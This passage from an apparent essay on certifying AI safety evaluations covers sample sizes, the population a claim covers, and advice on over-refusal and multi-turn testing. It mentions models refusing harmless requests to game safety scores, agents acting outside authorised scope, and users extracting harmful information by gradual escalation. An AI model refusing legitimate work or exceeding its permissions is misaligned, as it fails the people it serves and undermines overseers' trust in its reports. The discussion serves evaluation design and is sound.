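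For example, an evaluator needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total, to show with 95% confidence that the system violates at most 5% of requirements by more than ten percentage points. For a margin of one percentage point, the evaluator needs 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 416,000 in total. The formula gives such large numbers for small margins because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it doesn't account for the low variance of rare failures. If each requirement allows no failures and the evaluator looks for failure rates above 1%, the exact binomial calculation gives 119 requirements with 69 clean transcripts each, or about 8,200 in total.

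This takes many times as much grading as certifying one behaviour, but it supports a conclusion about requirements that the evaluator never tested. The conclusion holds only for the population of requirements that the evaluator sampled from. If security engineers write 2,000 rules for the coding agent and the evaluator samples 119, the result covers the other 1,881 rules but not a danger that all the engineers overlooked. Generating the rules with a language model makes a longer list practical, but the model may overlook the same dangers as the agent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave how to choose faithful requirements as an open problem.

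### Claims with a stated population

A certificate can still be useful despite these limits. An airline can use a measured engine failure rate if it knows the conditions to which the rate applies, even if it doesn't know how the engine would behave in every storm. The biosecurity researcher Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating AI safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what each one measured and which claims the results support. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan or regulation.

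For the coding agent, such a claim could read: "The agent acted outside its authorised scope in fewer than 1% of the recorded runs of this version between March and May, with its usual tools and permissions, as judged by security engineers using the attached rubric (95% confidence)." The developer would argue separately that use after May will be similar, and would name the changes that invalidate the certificate, such as access to a new tool. A customer who disagrees with that argument can still rely on the claim about March to May.

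Developers sometimes make claims that are much harder to bound. Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, points to Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" in the reliability claim behind this conclusion. A failure rate measured on a sample of transcripts couldn't establish the conclusion, because the conclusion also covers situations nobody has described.

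Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a set of tests someone built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests. A safety evaluation should measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be, which is different from measuring its capabilities. The harm can also be unintended, as when a user asks for the right dose of a drug and gets a dangerous answer.

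Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants measurement specialists and subject experts to design tests together, and that it warns against using refusals as the measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people in a crisis. Developers should measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Similarly, an agent could pass a certification test for unauthorised actions by refusing most of its work, so the evaluator should also report how often it completed authorised tasks.

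Anthropic also advises testing longer conversations, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A thousand clean single-prompt transcripts provide no evidence about the fifth message, so the evaluator should sample whole conversations. The three priorities Ryan lists from the post are to define the target before testing, check automated graders against human judgement and report the uncertainty.

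The post also recommends documenting the test configuration, partly so that others can reproduce the result. The configuration also affects whether results carry over to deployment, since some evaluations switch off the usual safeguards to measure the model's baseline behaviour. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. If an agent has internet access in deployment but not in testing, it will meet situations that no test transcript contains, and the developer will need new transcripts to certify its behaviour in them.
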